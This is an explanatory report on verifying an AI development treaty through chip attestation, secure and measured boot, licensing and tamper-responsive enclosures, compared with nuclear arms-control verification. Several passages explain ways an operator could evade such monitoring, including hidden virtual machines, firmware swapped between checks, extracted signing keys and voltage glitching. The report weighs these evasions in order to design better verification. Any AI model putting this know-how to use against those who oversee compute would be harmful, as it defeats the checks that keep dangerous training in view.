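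Nvidia can therefore fill three of the five roles for its own product. Its document *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists Nvidia as both endorser and reference value provider for its networking hardware. A state that suspects Nvidia of working with a rival government cannot accept this arrangement, although most customers can because they have to trust Nvidia anyway.

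The GPU's report also doesn't cover the driver, the program on the host computer that controls the GPU. One developer loaded a modified version of Nvidia's driver and was surprised that attestation still passed. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, explains why. The GPU measures its own firmware and fuses, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. The computer's main processor has to attest to the driver separately.

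On the newer Blackwell generation, customers combine a signed statement from the processor with a report from the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up with an Intel processor in which a remote party checks both. Intel documents a similar system with two independent verifiers, its own service and Nvidia's.

Large training runs depend on fast links between GPUs, but the evidence about these links is more limited. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Blackwell B300 systems and found that a customer could verify the main processor's evidence and the GPU's security mode, but not the program that manages the links between GPUs or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can communicate. Those tables are important to a treaty that limits large training runs because they help show which chips are working together.

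Attesting to one program also does not account for everything running on a chip. Confidential computing usually protects a virtual machine, a self-contained software computer that shares hardware with others. Gloria Z notes that an operator could attest to one compliant virtual machine and start a second one beside it that avoids all monitoring. The strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that supports an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is 10²⁴ operations. If an operator diverted 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, the hidden work would reach that threshold in about 116 days. Firmware that monitors the whole chip avoids this problem, as long as the operator cannot replace the firmware.

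### What the verifier has to trust

In measured boot, each component measures the next, so the record is only as trustworthy as the component that measures first. Nothing measures this root of trust, so Birkholz and colleagues need an endorser to vouch for it. Baker and colleagues compare malicious firmware that attests to itself to a compiler (a program that translates source code) that hides its own tampering. They propose that inspectors take a sample of chips, strip them down layer by layer and scan the memory that holds the firmware. Inspectors might scan only the first stage of the firmware to limit the cost and the exposure of secrets.

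The signing key must also stay inside the chip, and the power to certify new keys must stay with trusted parties. Anyone who can issue certificates can produce perfect reports for devices that do not exist. Gloria Z therefore treats the manufacturer's custody of keys as one of the hardest parts of the system to accept, since a handful of companies create the keys. Having several parties issue keys would spread the trust more widely but would not remove the need for it.

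Finally, someone has to read the reports and act on them. Secure boot stops unapproved firmware even if nobody is monitoring the device, whereas a device with measured boot alone will run altered firmware indefinitely if the verifier never requests a report. Interpreting the reports also takes judgement, since Nvidia has warned that repairs to the memory of some GPUs could cause mismatches unrelated to an attack.

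### Reference values when nobody trusts the designer

A matching hash shows that a device loaded the same file that someone measured earlier. If that file contained a back door, a match means the device loaded the back door too. Reference values are therefore only as trustworthy as the process that produces them, and today the designer usually controls that process.

A suspicious verifier would prefer to calculate the expected measurements itself, which requires the exact firmware file and the exact rules by which the chip measures it. On the Nvidia forum, the developer with the modified driver also asked whether there was any way to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU. The reply explained what the GPU measures but did not offer a method.

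As well as the file, the verifier needs a reproducible build to connect the compiled version that chips run to the source code that people review. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Gloria Z notes that reproducible builds are not yet normal practice, because builds often include details that vary from one machine to the next.

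The host state can also object that some of the code an AI chip measures may be the operator's own, and that giving that code to a rival to hash would defeat the purpose of confidential monitoring.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the host state and the verifier could create the reference values together by running a compliant start-up on an emulator, a software copy of the chip, inside a system that keeps each side's inputs secret. They describe this in only one sentence, but it might work as follows. The two sides would first agree on the emulator and the firmware version. The host state would then load its private code into the protected system, where the emulator would run the start-up and hash each component in order. Only the hashes would leave the system, and both sides would keep a copy to compare with real devices later.

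The procedure is partly circular. Baker and colleagues give confidential computing as an example of a suitable system, but it depends on attestation, and so on some vendor's hardware and reference values. They acknowledge elsewhere that such technology is secure only if the verifier has other reasons to trust the underlying machine. The two sides would need at least one computer that both had inspected and guarded. Finding one is still far easier than establishing trust in 20,000 AI chips.

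The emulator also has to copy the real chip exactly. If the designer had described the read-only code wrongly, genuine devices would fail the comparison from the first day, which would expose the discrepancy before anyone relied on the system. But the comparison would not detect a hidden circuit that leaves the measurements unchanged.

The parties could skip most of this for a dedicated monitoring device with open-source firmware and a reproducible build. Each would compile the source code itself and check that its hash matched the other's. AI chips have many more components and versions, and their vendors do not yet share a settled format for reference values. The IETF was still drafting one in March 2026, according to its list of *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

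### The gap between checks

Suppose the verifier queries a device on 1 March and again on 1 April, and both responses show the approved firmware. On 2 March, the operator restarted the device with altered firmware, and on 31 March restarted it again with the approved version. The second restart cleared the register, so the April response contains no trace of the four weeks when the altered firmware was running.

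The most direct remedy is a counter that the operator cannot reset. A simple one would count restarts, and the device would include the total in each signed statement. In the example, the verifier would learn that the device had restarted twice and could ask why. Baker and colleagues propose a more precise counter that advances on every clock cycle the chip spends without properly signed firmware, so it has to be large enough not to overflow. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero in under three seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last about 390 years.

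Baker and colleagues describe another method for devices that should never lose power. At start-up the verifier sends the device an encrypted password, which the device keeps only in memory that a power cut would erase. If the device can still return the password months later, it has been running the whole time. A power meter outside the device offers similar evidence and does not rely on the device's own hardware.

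The verifier can also query the device at random times. If unapproved firmware runs for a fraction *f* of the time, a single random check misses it with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 0.05 and *n* = 60, the probability that every check misses it is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty checks over three months is one every 36 hours on average.

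| Share of time on unapproved firmware | Chance that 60 checks all miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.001% | 14 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 54.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94.2% | 2,995 |

When *f* is small, the number of checks in the last column is roughly 3/*f*. Sampling is therefore good at catching sustained cheating but poor at catching brief lapses. With a counter, a single reading would reveal even a one-minute lapse since the previous reading.

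The formula also applies to a whole data centre if the verifier picks both the device and the moment at random. In a data centre with 20,000 monitoring devices, *f* = 0.05 could mean that 1,000 of them run altered firmware all the time. A total of 60 checks across the data centre would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one device were altered, the same chance of finding it would take about 60,000 checks, but an operator who can falsify the reports of only one device has little chance of hiding a large training run.

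These figures assume that the operator can neither predict the checks nor swap the firmware back before answering. If a device takes 40 seconds to restart, the verifier might demand an answer within five seconds, and would then have to decide how to treat a late or missing reply. Baker and colleagues note that such quick queries may be incompatible with an air gap, the complete disconnection of a data centre from outside networks. If the host state insists on an air gap, the verifier would depend more on counters that inspectors read on site.

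A further assumption is that every check on a device with unapproved firmware will detect that firmware. This fails if an attacker takes over the approved firmware while it is running, because the register still holds the hashes from start-up and every check will pass. It also fails if the operator has extracted the signing key.

### The security record of attestation

Most of the evidence on attestation keys comes from trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that are meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia's confidential computing depends on them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists 12 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's current versions. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk includes a 2023 attack, the first to defeat the integrity protection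 of AMD's version using software alone.

The most relevant results for a treaty came in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September, researchers disclosed that they had obtained a signing key from an older Intel system using equipment that cost less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts that they could then forge attestations that Intel's own checking software accepted. They used a forged attestation to join a test network meant to admit only genuine protected machines, and advised such networks to restrict who can join as a trusted member.

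Four weeks later, another disclosure, TEE.Fail, showed that the problem also affected newer Intel and AMD systems. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers had in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Although the keys came from the main processors rather than Nvidia's GPUs, the researchers could also use them to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI workloads without its protections. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

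The TEE.Fail attack required physical access to the machine. Commercial customers can partly rely on locked cages and cameras to prevent such access, because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers. Under a treaty, however, the suspected party owns the building, and Gloria Z describes key extraction in that setting as a relatively easy attack.

If an operator extracted a device's signing key, the verifier would receive a valid signature, the right random number and a full set of matching hashes. More frequent checks would not help, because every forged answer would pass. Giving each device its own key might limit the damage, since the operator would have to repeat the extraction on every device whose reports it wanted to forge. The verifier could revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

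These results concern general-purpose server processors, which must run any customer's software at high speed. A dedicated monitoring device could be much simpler and could keep its key and memory inside a tamper-responsive enclosure that would erase the key if anyone opened it. That should make the key harder to extract, but no such device has yet been publicly tested against a state with unlimited access to it. Until one has, a verifier would be wise to compare attestations with evidence that does not depend on the same keys, such as readings from its own power meters.

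## What counts as preventing a violation and what counts as detecting it

A treaty built on secure boot may still only detect the violations that matter most. Secure boot refuses unapproved firmware, while measured boot only records it, but unapproved firmware is rarely the most important violation. The parties worry about what the chips compute, such as an undeclared training run, and a chip with secure boot could log that run accurately without stopping it.

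The choice between prevention and detection therefore comes up at three levels:

- When a chip starts up with unapproved firmware, it can refuse to run the firmware or record it.
- When an operator submits a workload (a computing job, such as a training run) that breaks the rules, the chip can block the job or report it.
- When someone opens the device, it can disable itself or merely show signs of the damage.

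Researchers who argue about prevention are usually talking about workloads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that a treaty has to "prevent, and not just deter" violations because AI could cause a catastrophe so severe that later penalties would be pointless. Their argument is strongest for harms that arrive before anyone could respond. Neither position settles what a chip should do with unapproved firmware.

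A treaty could also make loading unapproved firmware a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that an uncooperative state has something to hide. A similar rule for firmware would give the verifier grounds to act early, but the verifier would still need other evidence to show that anyone had trained a forbidden model.

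### Four combinations of firmware and workload rules

Each choice about firmware can go with either choice about workloads.

| | Report forbidden workloads | Block forbidden workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse unapproved firmware | Complete workload certificates (Baker and colleagues) | Compliance-locked chips (Baker and colleagues); the guarantee processor, if set to block (Petrie and colleagues) |
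| Record unapproved firmware | Signed training records from the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab | No full proposal; releasing keys only to approved code comes closest |

The training records that Petrie and Aarne describe extend ordinary attestation, which covers the software a machine loads at the start, to any code or data it loads later for training. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm how the developer trained the model. But the developer could also train a second model on the same chips with different software and keep no record of it, so the records are evidence only about declared runs.

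Recording firmware is rarely combined with blocking workloads because the rule that blocks a workload usually sits in the firmware. If a chip will run any firmware, the operator can load a version without the rule.

A limit outside the chip avoids this problem. Scher and Thiergart discuss giving a group of 128 chips fast links to each other but very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry a model's text answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. The group could then serve users but not usefully join a large training run, whatever firmware its chips ran. Inspectors would need to monitor the cabling but would not need to see any code.

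### Secure boot as a precondition of detection

Workload certificates are the clearest example of why secure boot can serve a treaty that only detects violations. In the proposal by Baker and colleagues, the AI chip signs a certificate stating how it produced each result. The certificate might confirm that a model was produced from particular code and data, or that a particular model generated a text. The signature shows that a certificate is authentic, but the verifier also needs to know that no certificates are missing.

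Suppose a chip runs twelve jobs in a month, and the seventh is part of a secret training run. The approved firmware writes a numbered certificate for every job. If the operator deletes the seventh certificate, the verifier will notice the missing number. The operator could avoid this by loading altered firmware for the seventh job that writes no certificate and doesn't advance the count. The verifier would then receive eleven genuine certificates, numbered one to eleven.

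Secure boot closes this loophole because the chip will not run firmware that skips the log. The seventh job still runs, but it leaves a certificate that the host state must either hand over or explain. This design prevents unapproved firmware from running so that the verifier can detect forbidden training.

With measured boot alone, the verifier would learn that altered firmware had run during the month but not what the chip had computed in that time. The chip might have been used for a secret training run or an engineer's harmless test. Secure boot can therefore give a verifier better evidence about violations, even though people associate detection with measured boot. The verifier still needs proof that secure boot was on, which is one reason to use both.

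Baker and colleagues require only that secure boot be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody could practically disable it in secret. Switching off an optional secure boot feature also counts as tampering. An operator who wants to run altered firmware might succeed, but inspectors would find out. This gives a consistent detection-only design, in which the chip won't run unapproved firmware, reports forbidden workloads and shows signs of damage if someone opens it.

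The design has two important limits. A complete log can be hard to interpret, because an operator might disguise a model or its training data to make the certificate look harmless. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The certificates also help only with chips that the verifier knows about, because no outsider would read the certificates from a chip in a secret data centre, even if they were accurate.

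### Compliance-locked chips and operating licences

A compliance-locked chip prevents violations by blocking any workload that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues propose such chips mainly for secret data centres, where the chips would still enforce the rules even though nobody was monitoring them. The verifier would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps older data centres, to make sure no large stock of unlocked chips existed.

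The chip could get its instructions from outside, through operating licences, or decide for itself with automatic checks.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a signed file that permits a stated amount of work, and the meter tracks how much of it the chip has done. When the licence runs out, the throttle slows or stops the chip until the operator obtains another. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain chip functions.

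The chip checks a licence much as it checks firmware. It verifies the signature and requires a number higher than the last one it accepted, so neither a counterfeit nor an old licence will work. It also compares the device number in the licence with its own, because otherwise a single licence could unlock a whole data centre.

The meter could measure time, energy, arithmetic operations or traffic between chips. Clock cycles are a good choice if the chip tracks only one quantity, because they are easy to count and roughly follow the amount of computation in a training run. Using several meters would make tampering harder. The throttle can also be selective, for example by slowing only memory transfers. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot already works as an extreme throttle, since a chip with inauthentic firmware doesn't start.

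In the version Baker and colleagues sketch, the verifier reads the workload certificates and signs the next licence only if they show compliance. This does not stop the first violation. If a data centre had 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, a training run using all of them would pass a treaty limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. With 30-day licences, an operator who began such a run on the first day could reach about 26 times the limit before the licences expired.

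Licences could stop the run at the limit only if each one permitted no more than 10²⁰ operations. The verifier would then have to issue about 8,600 licences a day for this one data centre and read the certificates behind each one. Longer licences would be easier to manage but would prevent less. A licensing system of this kind is a detection system with an automatic penalty.

Automatic checks inside the device could act sooner. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which a guarantee processor sits on the data path into each AI chip and counts operations. Each processor keeps a list of every chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds, and how many operations each has performed. It attaches this list to any data it sends, and the receiving processor keeps the higher of the two counts for each chip.

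The list prevents double counting by keeping a separate count for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would add its 1,000 to A's 2,000 and report 3,000, and A would then add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With the list, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. Even for a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

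The same count could support a treaty that detects violations or one that prevents them. The processor could attach a signed total to a finished model and leave the verifier to object, or it could halt the run when the total reached the limit.

An operator could also get around halting by saving the unfinished model and loading it again as if it were new data, which would restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had confirmed its source or it was at least, say, three months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, an operator who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months.) The block would make this violation very slow but not impossible.

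Neither reporting nor blocking is obviously further developed in hardware. Ansari puts workload attestation, hardware-enforced licences and hardware off-switches in the same category of mechanisms that still require research and development.

### What happens when someone opens the device

Aarne and Petrie want the guarantee processor to support claims about an AI chip's past and future behaviour. In their technical report, they explain that the two kinds of claim need different physical protection.

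Suppose the host state claims that its chips did not take part in a large training run last quarter. The operator might have to open and alter many devices to fake the evidence. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector who finds a broken seal knows not to rely on that device's log. Seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring would be fairly simple to adapt, and they don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this unnoticed across a large share of a data centre.

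The operator may have stolen the signing key, so the verifier can treat the device's reports only as provisional until an inspector has checked the enclosure.

Suppose the host state promises that its chips will not take part in a large training run next quarter. A tamper-evident enclosure cannot enforce this promise, because the operator could break the seal, remove the part that blocks the run and carry on training even with inspectors watching. Enforcing it requires a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before anyone can remove that part.

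Such an enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls, with sensors that detect cuts or bends. The device could then destroy the chip in several ways. Capacitors could send a damaging surge through it, and designers could probably add these to existing boards. Thousands of tiny one-way switches inside the chip would be more effective, but the designer would have to build them in from the start. A more experimental option is a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it.

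The term "tamper-responsive" also covers devices that only erase their keys when tampered with. Erasing the keys protects evidence about the past but does not necessarily stop the AI chip from computing. A treaty that relies on blocking violations therefore has to specify that the monitoring device must disable the AI chip, not just itself.

An enclosure that generates its own key falls between the two types. The device derives its secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so any damage to the wall leaves it unable to produce the key. This design needs no battery, and it works well for evidence because a damaged device cannot sign anything. It is less suited to stopping a chip. The manufacturer could encrypt the chip's firmware under that key, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker who obtained the unencrypted firmware once, perhaps from one rogue employee, could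 unlock every device.

### Covert and overt adversaries

Which enclosure is sufficient depends on whether the violator cares about being caught. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to avoid detection, while an overt adversary is willing to cheat openly.

Petrie and Aarne treat the host state as a covert adversary when a treaty relies on verification alone, because a state that had openly abandoned the agreement would have no reason to deceive the monitors. When chips are supposed to enforce the rules, designers have to plan for both covert and open adversaries. A state could also switch from covert to open violation if it decided the treaty no longer served its interests.

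A state acting covertly could still assign hundreds of specialists to defeat the monitoring, and it might plant a subtle weakness while helping to design the hardware. But each additional person could reveal the effort, and each opened device could fail an inspection. An overt adversary doesn't face these constraints, so it could put thousands of experts to work finding a method that succeeds on one chip, then repeat it on an industrial scale. The cost of modifying each chip then matters a great deal, because an operator might have to alter thousands or millions of them to escape a licensing system.

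It is unclear whether existing hardware is good enough for this. Petrie and Aarne reported in 2025 that only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for this kind of security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken those devices, but Petrie and Aarne thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. O'Gara and colleagues add that much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs an enclosure that lets the heat out.

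The distinction also affects checks on workloads. A verifier might use an automatic classifier to look for signs of forbidden training in memory use and traffic between chips. Blocking a job only works if the classifier is right when the job starts, so an overt adversary could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it got through. A covert adversary takes a bigger risk by doing this, because the verifier can run a better classifier on the old logs a year later, or for as long as the logs are kept.

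### Designs that mix prevention and detection

Some designs are hard to label as prevention or detection, even with the levels separated. It helps to ask exactly what the chip stops and who can make it run again.

A chip that refused altered firmware and reported the attempt would both prevent the firmware from running and detect that someone tried to load it, but the report would not be evidence of a forbidden workload. Reporting is still worthwhile because refusal alone lets an attacker try in secret as many times as it likes. In a common attack on secure boot, the attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check so that the check wrongly passes, which may take many tries. A covert adversary would be much more reluctant to try if each failure left a record.

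A record can also help prevent violations if someone withholds a key until the measurements match the approved values. Confidential computing can already protect secret data this way. Unapproved code may still run, but it never receives the key. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad, who first developed the concept behind the guarantee processor, applies a similar idea to finished models. The hardware would encrypt a large model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and release them only after the model had passed its safety tests.

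This kind of lock prevents the use of particular data, not computation in general. It would stop an operator from taking an untested model out of the system, but the operator could still train another model with data and code it already held unencrypted. To prevent that, the chips would also have to block large training runs outside the protected system, which again requires control over their firmware.

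A treaty could require chips to have licences without giving the verifier a veto. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host state could use a small, known set of its own chips to approve licence requests, while the verifier monitored all communication with them. An AI chip would still stop without a licence, but the host state could always grant one. The verifier would see the request and could ask about a data centre it didn't recognise, so it could detect violations but not prevent them. The host state would also need backup approval chips in secure places, because a saboteur who destroyed the originals could stop every AI chip that depended on them.

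A chip with both secure boot and measured boot is the clearest case and probably the most useful. It could report workloads or block them, depending on its approved firmware.

### Protection, detection and recovery in ordinary firmware security

Companies that protect their own computers usually use both prevention and detection. *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), from the US standards agency NIST, announced guidelines for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering securely afterwards. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification, follows the same three-part structure.

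*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017 draft) notes that protection may be imperfect, or impractical for some devices, so a system also needs ways to discover an attack and repair the damage. The part that detects the damage must remain trustworthy even after an attacker has corrupted the firmware. A device that detects a problem but cannot repair it may alert an administrator, stop operating or do both.

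The draft uses the words differently from most writing on treaties. "Protection" covers measures that stop anyone from changing the stored firmware, such as signed updates. The draft classes the signature check at start-up as "detection", because the check finds changes that have already happened. This makes the central step of secure boot a form of detection. A treaty that required chips to "detect unauthorised firmware" could therefore mean two different things to the engineers building them.

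Recovery also needs different rules under a treaty. A company is usually glad when its server repairs itself overnight and avoids an outage. Regenscheid says that recovery systems should be able to log and report what they do, but allows them to act without notifying anyone. If a monitoring chip recovered without notifying the verifier, it could replace altered firmware with the approved version, and the verifier would not know that the altered version had run. A treaty would need to require the chip to save a signed record of the altered firmware before restoring the approved version.

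## Why arms control treaties detect violations rather than block them

Governments have had to choose between blocking violations and detecting them since the first plans to control nuclear weapons in 1946. Almost every arms control treaty since then has relied on detection. That record is not enough to settle what a monitoring chip should do, but some of the reasons for it also apply to AI.

### Nuclear safeguards and timely detection

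Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the model for the IAEA's agreements with these states. Paragraph 28 gives two objectives, "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material and deterrence "by the risk of early detection", but does not mention stopping a diversion.

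According to an IAEA booklet from the early 1980s, the agency has no means of physically preventing a breach, and its inspectors may not operate a plant or give orders to its staff. The inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements of random samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and tamper-evident seals.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can act without proving that a state diverted nuclear material. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, its governing board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. An AI treaty could apply the same rule when a monitoring device stops responding.

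The agency's glossaries define "significant" and "timely" numerically. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts, assuming it had already prepared everything else. The timeliness goal is the agency's target time for detecting a sudden diversion. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 IAEA glossary, and the timeliness goals from the 2001 glossary.

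| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds | As for the metals | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

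For metal, the goal is about three times the conversion time, so a fully prepared state could finish the parts before the next scheduled check. The agency accepted this sort of gap for practical reasons. According to the booklet, a full stocktake requires shutting down the plant and often takes longer than those seven to ten days, so checking that often would end production.

Measurement error sets another limit. The booklet puts typical errors at around 1% of the material measured, which would be 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities, in a plant that handles 2,000 kg of plutonium a year. The agency aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion through its accounts and a false alarm rate below 5%, and it investigated each alarm before drawing conclusions. According to the booklet, such targets depend on policy as well as physics. More recently the agency has set its targets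 state by state.

An AI treaty would need similar numbers. The parties would have to decide how much undeclared computation matters and how quickly the verifier must find it, then set the rate of attestation checks to match.

### The American standard of effective verification

The United States has judged its treaties with Moscow by a similar test. Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration sought "effective verification", which meant also catching smaller violations, because a rival that broke treaties at will would do political damage even if it gained no military advantage. Woolf finds that the two standards were much alike in practice.

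Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the Reagan administration, defined effective verification as detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in full in the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). This standard includes a kind of prevention, since the response is meant to keep the violator from gaining anything. It works only if a violation large enough to matter takes time, and the other party notices it early and can respond effectively.

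The standard also tolerates small violations. The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Five hidden warheads would have broken the treaty without changing the military balance. Violations involving computing power are harder to judge this way, because the importance of an undeclared training run depends on both its size and what the resulting model can do.

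Woolf describes the final judgement about compliance as essentially political. No treaty is completely verifiable, and the evidence nearly always leaves some doubt. How much doubt a government accepts also depends on how much it trusts the other side. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions, and Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it. A 2009 piece in the Foreign Service Journal argued that officials should say when effective verification is not possible, and that the United States can still pursue such an agreement if it serves American interests.

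People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can exploit this lack of a fixed standard. The preface to Allan Krass's *Verification*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable at all. Opponents of an AI treaty could similarly demand more certainty about firmware than any chip can provide.

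### Three inspections or seven

The attempt in the early 1960s to ban all nuclear tests is the clearest case of this kind of political judgement. Instruments could detect underground explosions from a distance but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union.

In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By December 1962 it was again willing to accept two or three. Kennedy's reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), said the American negotiator had mentioned eight to ten, a large reduction from the earlier demand for 12 to 20. The Soviet side believed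 the negotiator had said two to four. No interpreter was present at the conversations, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

By April 1963 the gap had narrowed to seven against three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev in a joint letter that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve" and raised the idea of a quota covering several years (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). A newspaper report from the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the figure at 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

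If 100 ambiguous tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random, each inspection has a 10% chance of being at the site of a secret test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of the ten tests |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 20 | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But even with exact figures, each government would still have had to judge whether a 53% chance was enough to deter cheating, and whether four more visits were worth the risk of spying. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

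The course of the talks supports Daley's reading. New seismic research explained some of the fall from 20 inspections to seven, but Kennedy administration officials also disagreed about how many they needed. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach agreement. If he meant it, no technical study of how many inspections were needed could have settled the dispute.

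In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The parties instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside each other's territory, and kept testing underground.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

Negotiators in the test-ban talks also faced an early version of the monitoring chip problem. In 1962 the Soviet Union showed interest in "black boxes", automatic seismic stations that would record tremors on its own territory. Kennedy thought two or three were too few and wanted them in the areas with the most earthquakes. He also wanted American or international observers to visit periodically and place portable seismometers on the same pedestals as the station's own. Comparing the two sets of readings would have shown whether the station was reporting accurately.

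Arms control specialists now call this authentication, in which the inspecting side confirms that a device gives accurate readings and that nobody has altered it. The host state does a separate check, called certification, to confirm that the device is safe and is not collecting or transmitting secrets. The two procedures can easily interfere with each other. If the host takes a device apart in private to look for a transmitter, it could add a circuit that falsifies the readings. An inspector who takes the device away to look for such a circuit could add a transmitter.

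One solution is to make more devices than necessary and choose among them at random. Suppose the host state supplies 20 identical devices, and the inspectors pick one for use and take five others home to dismantle. Altering three of the 20 gives the host its best chance, about 8%, of getting an altered device into use while all five dismantled devices are clean. It also gives the host a 60% chance of being exposed, provided the inspectors can recognise an altered device when they take one apart.

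The inspectors cannot take home the device that was in use, because it may have stored secrets. An information barrier limits what they can learn from the device on site. In the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed systems that would measure the radiation from a weapon component but show the inspector only a red or green light. The inspector would learn whether the component met an agreed description but would not see the measurements, which could reveal the component's design.

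Monitoring chips could make part of this easier. With open-source firmware, a reproducible build and measured boot, the host can certify the code and the verifier can authenticate it without either having to take the device away. The silicon still needs physical checks, and finding an extra circuit among billions of transistors is much harder than checking a simple radiation detector.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of the lessons for AI, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without revealing secrets. This is the hard part, so the study's conclusion depends on unfinished research.

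### Access that reassures and access that exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a general explanation for failures like the comprehensive test ban. A state needs to see enough of its rival's forces to know the rival is complying. But as Daley summarises the argument, the same access can reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If reassurance requires more access than the rival can safely give, the two states keep arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement. Coe and Vaynman test this explanation on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War.

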